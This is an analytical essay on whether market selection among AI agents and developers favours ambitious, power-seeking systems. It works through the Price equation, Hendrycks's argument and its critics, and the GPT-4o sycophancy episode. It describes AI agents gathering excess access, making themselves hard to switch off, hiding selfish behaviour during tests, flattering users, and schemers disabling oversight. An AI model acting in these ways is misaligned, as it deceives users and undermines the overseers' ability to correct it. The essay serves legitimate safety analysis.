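# Whether competition among AI agents and their developers selects for ambition

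## What selection requires and what "ambition" means here

Selection occurs when some variants of a thing leave more copies or successors than others because of a trait they have. Charles Darwin used the idea to explain living things, but it is not limited to them. Economists have long compared markets with evolution, and the English novelist Samuel Butler applied the idea to machines as early as 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

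The current debate is about AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and AI agents. Agents are models with tools that let them carry out long tasks on their own, for example by writing and running code, sending messages or spending money. Developers train many versions of a model and release few. Customers keep some agents and cancel others, and engineers tend to build the next version on whatever did well. If agents that gain more resources, influence or copies of themselves than their work requires do better in this selection, they could become common even if nobody trained them to do this. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that something like this is likely. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that people control which systems continue, and so need not end up with selfish ones.

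The argument rests on three claims: that some AI systems spread more than others, that the traits which spread pass to successors, and that those traits amount to ambition. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. Sales figures can show the first, but the second and third are much harder to show.

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry that does not involve selection. They pointed out that more resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may seek them as a means to its own. The selection argument does not depend on theirs.

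### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test of whether selection can operate comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

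There is variation among the coding assistants that several firms now sell if they differ, for example, in the underlying model, the standing instructions (the prompt) or how much of a customer's computer system they take control of. Fitness here means how often people release a system, keep it, copy it, build on it or imitate it. There is differential fitness if customers renew some assistants and drop others, so that a year later more copies of one are running. There is heredity if next year's version of an assistant resembles its predecessor more than it resembles its rivals.

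Selection requires only a little resemblance between parent and offspring. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, asks only that they be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Lewontin specified no mechanism and thought cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. Hendrycks, who prefers the word "retention", can therefore count as retention customised versions of an older agent, agents that imitate older agents, and even models that developers train from scratch, if they reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. AI systems can also pass on what they acquire during use, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in describing work on AI that evolves. A developer can train the next model on records of the last one's work, which include its habits.

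Lewontin's 1970 version of the heredity condition requires fitness itself to be heritable. His later version, which suits AI better, requires only that the trait be heritable. As Godfrey-Smith points out, if tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, average height rises even if height brings no advantage in the next generation. Similarly, if firms selling agents that take broad permissions had one good year, the habit could spread among agents and stay common after the advantage had gone.

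Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin mentions two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than either can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population grows. Selection can therefore change the mix of AI agents even in a booming market, where they are not competing for a fixed stock of customers.

These conditions are therefore easy to meet, and meeting them does not set AI systems apart. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example, and Boudry and Friederich grant that many forms of market competition qualify.

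### Individuals, copies and generations

A claim that a trait is spreading depends on what it is spreading among. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) lists four choices behind any statement about selection: the unit, the set of units being compared, the character of interest, and the measure of success that counts as fitness. Biologists seldom have to think about the unit because it is usually an organism, but with AI there are at least four candidates.

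| Individual | A copy or successor | A generation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another running instance of the same weights; a fine-tuned variant; a later version | From one release to the next |
| Agent product (a model with its prompt, tools and permissions) | Another installation; the next version | One contract period or one version |
| Prompt | The same text in another system, edited or not | One round of reuse |
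| Company | A spin-off, or a rival that takes over its methods | No natural one; a year will serve |

"Weights" are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model behaves. A fine-tuned variant is an existing model trained further on new data. A lineage is a chain of such systems, each made from or modelled on the one before.

What people copy is often different from what succeeds, so it matters which part of an agent produces a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains the terms philosophers of biology use for this distinction. A replicator gives rise to copies, while an interactor meets its environment as a whole and so determines how well the replicators do. Customers judge a complete agent at work, and the vendor then copies its weights and instructions. If that agent oversteps because of one sentence in its prompt, its commercial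 success spreads that sentence, but another firm that builds on the bare model gets none of the overstepping.

Another difficulty is that counting offspring per individual ignores how long a generation takes. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism in which every individual splits into two, one type every day and the other every two days. Both types have two offspring per individual, but the fast type doubles daily while the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. Since AI versions appear at uneven intervals, it is safer to count the copies at the start and end of a fixed period.

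Companies fit the requirements for selection worst because they rarely have offspring, so a firm that outlives its rivals has only persisted. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant, Lecointre and colleagues, 2026), which discusses things like tumours and microbial communities, distinguishes such persistence from Darwinian selection, which requires heritable variation and differences in reproduction. Godfrey-Smith is similarly reluctant to describe pure culling, where some die and nobody reproduces, as evolution by natural selection. Companies do, however, imitate each other. When one lab adopts another's method, a trait passes between systems that are not parent and successor, which is called horizontal transmission. This spreads traits quickly but also mixes lineages, which Boudry and Friederich think somewhat weakens selection.

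The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* gives a test for whether a composite of humans and AI counts as one individual. The composite would pass only if it varied, reproduced and transmitted its organisation in ways that let selection act on it as a whole. Few firms, taken together with the AI systems inside them, meet this test today.

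### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions give a yes or a no. To find out how far a trait's average moves, biologists use an equation that George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait a system has, w is its fitness (how many copies or successors it leaves), and a bar means an average over the population. Δz is the difference in the trait between a system's successors and the system itself. The change in the trait's average equals the covariance of trait and fitness plus the fitness-weighted average change between parent and successor, both divided by mean fitness. The covariance is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Gardner calls the covariance term "selection"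 and the other term "transmission".

To derive the equation, let q be a type's share of the starting population, and q′ the share of the later population that descends from it, so that q′ = q·w/w̄. The old average is the sum of q·z over all types, and the new one is the sum of q′·(z + Δz). Subtracting the old average from the new one gives the sum of (q′ − q)·z, which is the selection part, plus the sum of q′·Δz, which is the transmission part.

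In a hypothetical example, three variants of an agent start with 100 copies each. They differ in how often they take more access than a task needs, such as the password to a whole database when one table would do.

| Variant | Tasks with excess access | Copies at start | Copies one period later | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| B | 20% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| C | 30% | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

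The starting average is 20%, and mean fitness is 1. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait, (8 + 20 + 36)/3 = 21.3, minus 20, or 1.3 percentage points. If copies are faithful, the transmission part is zero, and the average rises from 20% to 21.3%. It rises because there are fewer copies of A and more of C, although no single agent has changed.

If the developer also retrains the agents in each generation and this removes a tenth of the trait, the successors of A, B and C take excess access in 9%, 18% and 27% of tasks. The selection part is still +1.3 points, but the transmission part is −2.1 points, so the average falls to 19.2%. The two parts cancel when retraining removes 6.25% of the trait, because reducing 21.3% by a sixteenth brings the average back to 20%.

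That break-even figure depends on how much the trait increases copying. In the table, each extra percentage point of excess access is associated with 2% more copies. Had the copies ended up at 50, 100 and 150, the average would have risen to 23.3%, and retraining would have had to remove about 14% of the trait to keep the average unchanged. Because retraining can offset selection in this way, a steady average is weak evidence that selection is absent. Godfrey-Smith reproduces a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in a clearly heritable trait and those with more of it have more offspring, yet the next generation looks exactly like the last because offspring tend to have slightly less of the trait than their parents.

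The equation cannot forecast. If the same fitnesses held for another period, the copies would number 64, 100 and 144 and the average would reach 22.6%, but that assumption comes from outside the equation. The average in this example could not pass 30% unless a new variant appeared. Frank calls the equation a mathematical identity because it holds for any two populations once the members of one are matched to the members of the other, even arbitrarily. Critics have compared it to a footballer's advice to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that advice, because it states the aim. The fact that the equation applies to AI systems is therefore not evidence about them. Somebody has to measure whether excess access goes with more copies, and how much of it survives into the next version.

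Measuring a covariance does not establish its cause. Variant C might sell better because it is cheaper, while its tendency to acquire passwords contributes nothing to sales. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and Godfrey-Smith holds that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help to cause the differences in reproduction. Excess access becomes more common in either case. But a developer can remove a hitchhiking trait without losing customers, whereas removing a trait that makes C good at its job would put any developer at a disadvantage.

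### Selection among systems and the training of one system

Training differs from selection, though it also improves a system step by step and people sometimes describe it as evolution. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a program calculates how the model's error would change with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. This changes the contents of a single model, whereas selection changes how many systems there are of each kind without altering their contents.

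*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that both processes fit one mathematical form. Each step is a push towards better performance, rescaled by a factor that depends on the situation, plus a bias term and some noise. In a population, the rescaling factor is the amount of variation in the traits. As the variants cluster closer around their average, the population formula turns into one for updating a single set of numbers. Frank states explicitly that this is not an empirical hypothesis, and the shared form does not make a training run a population of competing agents.

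Training and selection among finished systems also differ in who sets the target. In training, the developer writes down what counts as error or reward. Fitness among finished systems is whatever gets a system kept and copied, which nobody may have written down. In the Price equation, retraining between versions belongs to transmission. A developer who saves several checkpoints (versions of a model from different moments or runs of training) and releases one of them is first training and then selecting.

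### Artificial, unconscious and blind selection

In artificial selection, people use their own criteria to choose which variants continue, as when a lab releases the checkpoint that scores best on its tests. In unconscious selection, Darwin's term, people favour the individuals they like without meaning to change the breed, as when thousands of users each keep the assistant that asks them for permission least often. In blind selection, circumstances alone determine which variants continue, as might happen with programs that copied themselves from computer to computer without supervision.

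Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from open environments. Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation hold for all of these, so neither can settle whether humans doing the selecting would keep ambition out.

### Ambition as behaviour

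Ambition here means a lasting tendency to gather resources, influence or copies beyond what the assigned task needs. The definition concerns conduct, so it applies whether or not an AI system wants anything. The tendency has to show up across tasks and over time, so a single odd episode doesn't count. Neither does raising money on the owner's instructions, because that is the assigned task. A tester can check for ambition by giving an agent jobs for which known permissions, budgets and contacts suffice, and counting how often it takes more. The percentages in the worked example come from counts of this kind. They are a rather crude indicator, since an agent may take the master password out of carelessness. The evidence of ambition is stronger if the agent also hoards budget or resists having its access cut back.

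A product can spread widely without aiming to. Google's Chrome browser displaced Internet Explorer because people preferred it. An agent that aims to spread would act to create more copies of itself, for instance by renting a server and installing itself there when its task did not require it. Such an agent could still fail to spread if customers noticed and cancelled.

The main writers in this debate mean different things by "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that increases a system's propagation, often at others' expense, with or without intent. He says that an AI which automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often an example, so by his definition a good deal of ordinary commercial success already counts. Boudry and Friederich reserve the literal sense of the word for agents that understand their own situation and have their continued existence among their unconditional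 goals, whatever their designers want. Ambition falls between the two. Identifying it takes more than sales figures but doesn't require knowing the system's goals, and unlike either kind of selfishness, it can be counted in a log of what an agent did. The worked example assumed a link between ambition and fitness, but whether real customers, developers and markets create one is an empirical question.

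## The argument that selection will favour selfish AI agents

People worried that competition could produce machines with interests opposed to ours long before AI existed. Boudry and Friederich quote Samuel Butler's 1863 prediction that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". They point out that many early predictions of this kind treated evolution as progress towards ever greater intelligence, with machines as the inevitable next step.

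In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which people can copy and edit minds, and asked which kinds of mind would come to dominate. He argued, without relying on the idea of progress, that minds that spent time on play, art or friendship would lose out to minds that put everything into work and reproduction. Competition could therefore remove much of what makes life worth living without anybody wanting it to. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to machine learning. Training selects behaviours that score well from a huge range. Some of these could be what he called influence-seeking patterns, which score well because doing well is a good way to gain influence.

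Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, turned the worry into an explicit argument built on Lewontin's conditions.

### The argument step by step

His paper's two main claims are that evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour and that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. The argument runs as follows, with the conditions it relies on stated explicitly.

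1. Many AI agents will exist, and they will differ. Hendrycks expects agents to improve gradually while many organisations use them, and thinks it unlikely that one system will leap far ahead of all others. Armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt agents to their own needs. He adds that a mixed population withstands shocks better, and that groups of differing models tend to make better decisions than any single one.
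2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what already works. Rapid progress doesn't break the resemblance, in his view. It only packs more generations into a year, each of them close to the last.
3. Some agents will spread more than others. Accurate, cheap and adaptable agents win customers, and competitors imitate whatever sells, as they did with TikTok's short clips.
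4. Competition will weaken safety measures. Careful developers lose ground to less careful ones, and human checks cost time and money. A firm whose agent has produced good advertisements for a year will give it vaguer instructions, and eventually perhaps a bank account and the power to hire and fire.
5. Selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. Animals also cooperate, but Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind this would not make very capable AI systems kind to humans.
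6. So the most influential AI agents will be selfish.

Hendrycks is not consistent about how strong this conclusion is. In his paper's outline of the argument, he writes that evolutionary forces *could* give the most influential agents selfish tendencies, but in his lecture slides he claims that advanced AIs *will* be selfish. He thinks the basic conditions for selection are sure to hold, so the only open question is how intense it will be, which depends on how fast agents adapt, how varied they are and how fiercely their developers compete. But even if selection occurs, it may not make agents selfish, because retraining could remove selfish traits as fast as selection adds them.

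The premise that agents vary is less secure than their number suggests, because many agents can be copies of the same model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how the two populations affect each other's growth, notes that AI instances of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can affect all of them at once. Agents built on the same model can still differ in their prompts, tools and permissions, which is probably enough variation for the argument.

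Boudry and Friederich ask where new variants of AI agents would come from. Copying errors may produce some, but engineers can also make large changes on purpose, and Hendrycks doesn't make clear which he expects. The source matters because a developer who redesigns an agent between versions can remove a tendency that built up over several earlier versions.

Their main objection is that the argument shifts between two senses of "natural selection". The premises about variety, resemblance and spread need only Lewontin's minimal conditions, which hold just as well when a person does the choosing. The premise about selfishness generalises from lions and cuckoos, which nobody bred. Boudry and Friederich point to dogs, many of which breeders have made gentle. Hendrycks replies that developers under competition pick whatever keeps them competitive, so human choice changes little. If he is right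 about that, the argument depends heavily on the premise that competition weakens safety.

### Whether competition has already made AI less safe

Hendrycks thinks the history of AI already shows the trend. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and each of its parts had a known function. In the 2010s the leading developers turned to deep learning, in which a system learns its own methods from data or practice. AlphaZero received only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It could also master other games, but its makers could no longer see how it chose its moves. Large language models then learned from internet text with even less human guidance and picked up abilities that nobody had planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.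 In Hendrycks's account, people had less oversight at each step, and the fittest systems had fewer safety properties.

Hendrycks is right that AI systems have become harder to understand. That matters for safety, but a system can be hard to understand without behaving harmfully, and Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess. It is also unclear that competition made systems harder to understand. Researchers adopted deep learning because it worked much better, and they would probably have done so without commercial rivals. AlphaZero, for example, used deep learning but had no customers to win. To show that competition was responsible, Hendrycks would have to compare developers of similar systems under stronger and weaker competition, which he does not do. He also gives little weight to the safety measures that developers added. ChatGPT's developers tried to train it to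 refuse dangerous requests, a safeguard Deep Blue did not need, though users soon found ways round the refusals.

Opacity seems to have spread as a by-product of deep learning, which was adopted because it performed well. The history contains almost no evidence about ambition, since neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero could acquire anything outside a game.

The role of competition is clearer in some of the cases in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a petrol tank that could explode in rear-end collisions. Around the launch of Microsoft's AI search engine in February 2023, a company executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Weeks after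 the launch, it emerged that the chatbot had threatened users.

These cases show that a race can make a company careless, but not how often this happens. A jury also later held Ford liable for the deaths, and liability pushes companies to be more careful. The premise is therefore plausible for particular firms at particular times, but not established as a general rule. Carelessness also need not favour ambition, since a company that skips its tests may just ship an agent that doesn't work very well.

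### Three routes from fitness to ambition

Hendrycks expects certain traits to arise repeatedly in successful AI systems, as eyes evolved independently in separate branches of life. One of these traits is being useful. Three others could lead towards ambition: seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power that serves the owner.

People adopt some agents that only seem useful. Hendrycks attributes this partly to training, which rewards a model for answers that people judge to be right. When those people are mistaken, training rewards false answers that match their beliefs, and the model learns to tell users what they want to hear. Such an agent can become very popular, but it would be ambitious only if it used people's trust to gain more access, money or influence than its work required.

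Being hard to switch off helps an agent in a different way. Suppose a firm uses two agents, one that it can remove in an afternoon and one that is built into its payroll, ordering and customer records. When the firm next cuts costs, it will probably remove the first and keep the second, even if its own engineers did all the work of integrating it. Accounting software has had the same advantage for decades. Hendrycks also imagines agents that make themselves hard to remove, for example by persuading their operators that an easy off switch makes them less reliable. That would be ambition, but an agent can have the survival advantage without it.

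Gaining power that serves the owner is the route closest to ambition. An agent with more influence and resources can achieve more for its owner, who then has reason to keep it and extend its reach. But power that the owner grants for a job is part of the job, so only power beyond what the job needs counts towards ambition, such as an administrator's password that the agent keeps after finishing the work. An owner who looks only at results may not notice this extra power, or may even like it because it could be useful later.

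### Two instructions about the law

To illustrate how competition could reward bad conduct, Hendrycks describes two agents whose owners set them different limits. One owner says "don't break the law". The other, a less responsible company, says "don't get caught breaking the law" and also lets its agent risk getting caught if the profits would cover the fines.

The two agents usually act the same way. They differ when an illegal act, such as stealing a rival's trade secret, would be profitable and would probably go unnoticed. The agent with the looser instruction then has an extra option, and it can still choose the lawful one. If it chooses well, it will do at least as well as the law-abiding agent every time and sometimes better. Its owner then earns more and expands, and competitors copy the approach, so the looser instruction spreads.

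The argument assumes that the agent judges the risks correctly. Suppose an illegal act brings in $100,000 and the fine is $1 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is $50,000, so the agent gains $50,000 on average. If the agent believes the chance is 5% but it is really 15%, the expected fine is $150,000, so the agent loses $50,000 on average. A law-abiding agent avoids this loss because it would not commit the act whatever it believed about the chance of detection.

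Selection also depends on whether detection affects one copy of an agent or all of them. For risks that a whole type shares, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* uses a model in which selection favours the types that grow fastest over time. A type can have the best average result in a single year and still grow more slowly than others in the long run. Suppose a law-abiding agent multiplies its copies by 1.5 every year. A law-breaking agent multiplies its copies by 1.8 in a normal year, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a scandal that leaves only a tenth of the affected copies.

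| | Growth in copies over ten years |
|---|---|
| Law-abiding agent | 58-fold |
| Law-breaking agent, scandals strike a tenth of its copies each year | 132-fold |
| Law-breaking agent, one scandal strikes all its copies at once | 20-fold |

Hendrycks's example is right only for some ways of punishing offenders. Selection favours the looser limit if customers discover the law-breaking one at a time and each drops the agent. But if a regulator bans the whole model after one discovery, selection favours the stricter limit, even though the looser one looked better in nine years out of ten.

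Even where the looser limit wins, competition has spread obedience to a less scrupulous instruction rather than ambition. The law-breaking agent does what its owner told it to do, and the profits go to the owner. This is bad enough, but an ambitious agent would go further, for example by keeping some of the money or widening its own access without being asked.

### Why no agent needs to plan for power

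Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, known as instrumental convergence, starts from a single capable agent, which can work out that staying switched on and having more resources would help it achieve whatever goal it has. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," quoted in Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

The selection argument is about a population of agents, and it could work even if no agent reasoned this way. If agents happened to differ in how hard they were to remove, the ones that were hard to remove would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the formats and algorithms that social media platforms use to hold attention. Platforms develop the ones that keep people watching and discontinue the rest, so the most addictive survive. This happens even though a video format has no plans,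 and it doesn't require the platform to intend any harm to its users.

This affects which agents might be dangerous, what would count as evidence, and which remedies would help. Instrumental convergence requires an agent capable enough to see that power is useful, and a researcher can look for such reasoning in a single model. Selection does not require much intelligence, since it acts even on viruses. In a passage that Quillette quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that evolvable AI could be a risk long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Selection happens over successive generations, so testing a single model cannot show it. Making one developer's model safe would address much of the worry about that model, but if the selection argument is right, a less restrained agent from another developer could still displace it.

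Boudry considers selection a better-founded mechanism than instrumental convergence. It is well known that selection can produce selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. But he disagrees with Hendrycks about how selection applies to AI.

Hendrycks includes some instrumental convergence in his argument from selection. In his story about the future, agents purposefully manipulate their overseers, and many develop self-preservation because they can achieve their goals only while they continue to function. Combining the two arguments makes sense, because planning could explain why some agents start to gather power and selection could explain why those agents become common. But anyone who doubts that AI agents will plan to gain power can also doubt the combined argument.

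Hendrycks also describes a more extreme possibility, which he calls fitness convergence. If agents could edit their own goals, those that came to value their own spread above everything else would outcompete the rest. This is close to Bostrom's scenario from 2004. Spreading does become an aim here, but only because Hendrycks assumes that competing agents rewrite themselves and that nobody can stop them.

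### The gap between spreading and ambition

The argument is weakest where it moves from spreading to a worrying kind of selfishness. Hendrycks takes what he calls an information-centered view, in which a selfish agent spreads its own information, such as its code or design. If selfishness means this, then the claim that the most influential agents are selfish follows almost directly from the claim that some agents spread more. The alarming part of the conclusion, that such agents would seek power and resist deactivation, needs further support.

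Hendrycks concedes in an appendix that selfishness in his sense doesn't entail collusion, power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent that hoards power may do worse than one that gives some up to create other agents that help each other. An agent could even sacrifice itself to save others that carry similar information. He adds that pursuing individual power to an extreme can reduce fitness, and notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where there are no predators.

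Boudry and Friederich find the same gap in the argument by comparing it with the biology of genes. Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene" is a metaphor for how genes spread, and under some conditions genes spread by making animals altruistic. The genes of cocker spaniels have spread widely because people find floppy ears cute, but that doesn't make the dogs selfish. By the same reasoning, an agent's weights could be copied onto millions of computers even if the agent never took more than it needed.

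The concession weakens a claim about ambition less than a claim about power-seeking alone, because ambition also includes making more copies of oneself. An agent that regularly gave away its own budget to set up unrequested copies of itself would still be ambitious.

To get from spreading to ambition, one has to add that gathering more than a task needs causes an agent to spread, even after people have reacted to it. A simple formula separates the parts of this claim. For one extra unit of excess access, money or influence, the change in the number of copies is roughly:

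b × k + d − c

Here k is how much the extra unit improves the agent's results, and b is how strongly better results increase copying. The unit also protects the agent from removal, by an amount d, and reduces copying by an amount c because people notice and object. Selection favours ambition when b × k + d is greater than c. In the hypothetical case of agents A, B and C, if excess access caused the extra copies, the 2% more copies per percentage point of excess access would be the total of these effects.

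On Hendrycks's premises, fierce competition raises b, because customers and developers reward small differences in performance, and weaker safety measures lower c. But the premises do not establish that k or d is large. There is reason to expect k to be small, since excess is by definition what the task did not need. It could still be positive if access acquired for one task helped with the next, or if needs were hard to predict. For example, an agent that takes broad permissions at the start will have to stop and ask less often than one that takes too few. The term d, protection from removal, covers the "hard to switch off" route, but only where the excess itself makes removal harder.

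The link between resources and copies is much more direct in wild animals than in AI agents. A lion that gains access to more females has more offspring without anyone's approval. An AI agent's gains normally go to its owner, and more copies of the agent appear only if people decide to run them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that this will remain so at first, with humans deciding which systems receive computing power and so which lineages grow. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that humans would initially select cooperative AIs, but they expect selection to go beyond human control once AI systems run most processes and deal mainly with each other.

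This suggests a more defensible version of the argument, which has two stages. In the first, firms hand decisions to agents because agents are cheaper and faster, which doesn't require the agents to be ambitious. In the second, agents choose, design and pay for other agents, so they can turn whatever they gather directly into more copies, and the comparison with lions begins to fit. The premises support the first stage fairly well. They don't show that ambition would spread during that stage, while people can still object, or that people would hand over enough decisions for the second stage to begin.

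In reply to the point about objections, Hendrycks argues that people can select only against what they see. Volkswagen's software lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and allowed more in normal driving. An agent could likewise behave well during tests and selfishly afterwards, so developers would fail to weed it out. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent which hides selfish aims must already have them, so concealment cannot explain where they came from. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, the deceit would have to build up over many generations without developers reacting at any stage, and say they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

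They are right about the origin of such aims, but selection can favour aims it didn't create. A variant that hides its excess could arise through an accident of training, and concealment would then help it last. The cost c can also be low without deception, if customers never check what access their agents have.

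## GPT-4o: a model released on user approval and defended by its users

Customers also don't object to traits they like. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT on 13 May 2024, is probably the best-documented example. OpenAI used customers' ratings both to train the model and to decide which version to release. When the company removed the model, some customers campaigned to get it back. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default model, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

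OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after its launch, so the name covers a series of versions. They differed in sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear.

### How OpenAI picks a version

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a release went wrong, gives the fullest description of the process. Engineers start with a base model trained on a large body of text. They train it further on good example answers, then use reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI tests many small changes separately and combines the promising ones into a candidate for release.

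The candidate then goes through several kinds of test. Automated tests measure its maths, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talk to it at length, which they call a "vibe check". Some safety tests can block a release, though in early 2025 these dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gives the candidate to a small group of users while others keep the current version, and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they use the product.

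User approval is therefore both a reward during training and a criterion for release, so both parts of the Price equation could increase sycophancy.

### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

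In its second explanation, OpenAI wrote that the update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the automated and A/B results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

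The New York Times published a harsher account than OpenAI's. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports the Times's findings that a candidate version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company has reason to play down a warning, and former staff may remember their warning as clearer than it was. In both accounts, though, OpenAI gave more weight to user data than to staff doubts.

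People can return to a chatbot often without thinking well of it. If return visits decided the release, OpenAI was selecting for a model that people use out of habit, and habitual use is closer to commercial success than a thumbs-up is.

A small group of trial users had liked the new version of GPT-4o, but it provoked a public backlash within days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman admitted GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

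### What choosing the favourite does to other traits

A developer can make a trait more common without measuring it. Suppose a company releases whichever of eight candidate models has the highest user approval, and that approval and sycophancy are jointly normal across candidates with a correlation of 0.3. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The released model's expected sycophancy is 0.3 times that, or about 0.43 standard deviations above average.

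Adding candidates increases the shift, but less and less:

| Candidates | Expected approval of the winner | Expected sycophancy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

A shift of 0.43 standard deviations is hard to notice in one release, and about one time in three the winner would be less sycophantic than the average candidate. But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025. If each round's candidates had matched the previous winner on average and varied as much as before, five rounds would have added about 2.1 standard deviations. These figures are hypothetical, since OpenAI has not published the real correlation. The total also assumes that the trait carries over fully from one version to the next, which it may not.

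On the same assumptions, preventing the shift would lower approval only slightly. If the developer measures sycophancy and deducts 0.3 points from a candidate's approval score for each standard deviation of it, the winner is no more sycophantic than average, and its expected approval falls from 1.42 to 1.36. A test with as much noise as signal would still remove the shift and leave approval at about 1.30. OpenAI had no such test in April 2025. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

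If the correlation were stronger, a developer would lose more of the gain in approval by removing the shift. At 0.8, the loss would be about 40% of the gain, and a developer under competitive pressure might well refuse to accept that.

### Different motives behind the same flattery

In the arithmetic, sycophancy is a number, with no account of what inside the model produces it. The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris address this with their behavioural selection model, which predicts an AI system's motivations from what causes a pattern of behaviour to be selected. Selection acts on "cognitive patterns", which are roughly pieces of the system's internal processing that drive its actions. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* presents the idea as a causal graph, in which one possible consequence of an action is that the pattern behind it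 has influence once the developer deploys the system. The patterns that do most to bring this about are the most likely to be in the deployed system.

For GPT-4o, the chain might run from a flattering answer to a thumbs-up, from there to a higher reward, and then to a good A/B result and release. Three kinds of pattern could start it:

- A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
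- A schemer has some other long-term goal and wants influence after release because influence would help with that goal.
- A kludge is a bundle of habits that happened to do well in training. The post's own examples include sycophantic remarks to the user.

A kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer all flatter the user during training, so they would score alike in an A/B test. After release, a kludge keeps flattering, and if it does nothing else, it is not ambitious. A schemer would be ambitious, and might try to disable oversight or influence how developers train later models. A fitness-seeker could become ambitious if it found new ways to get itself selected.

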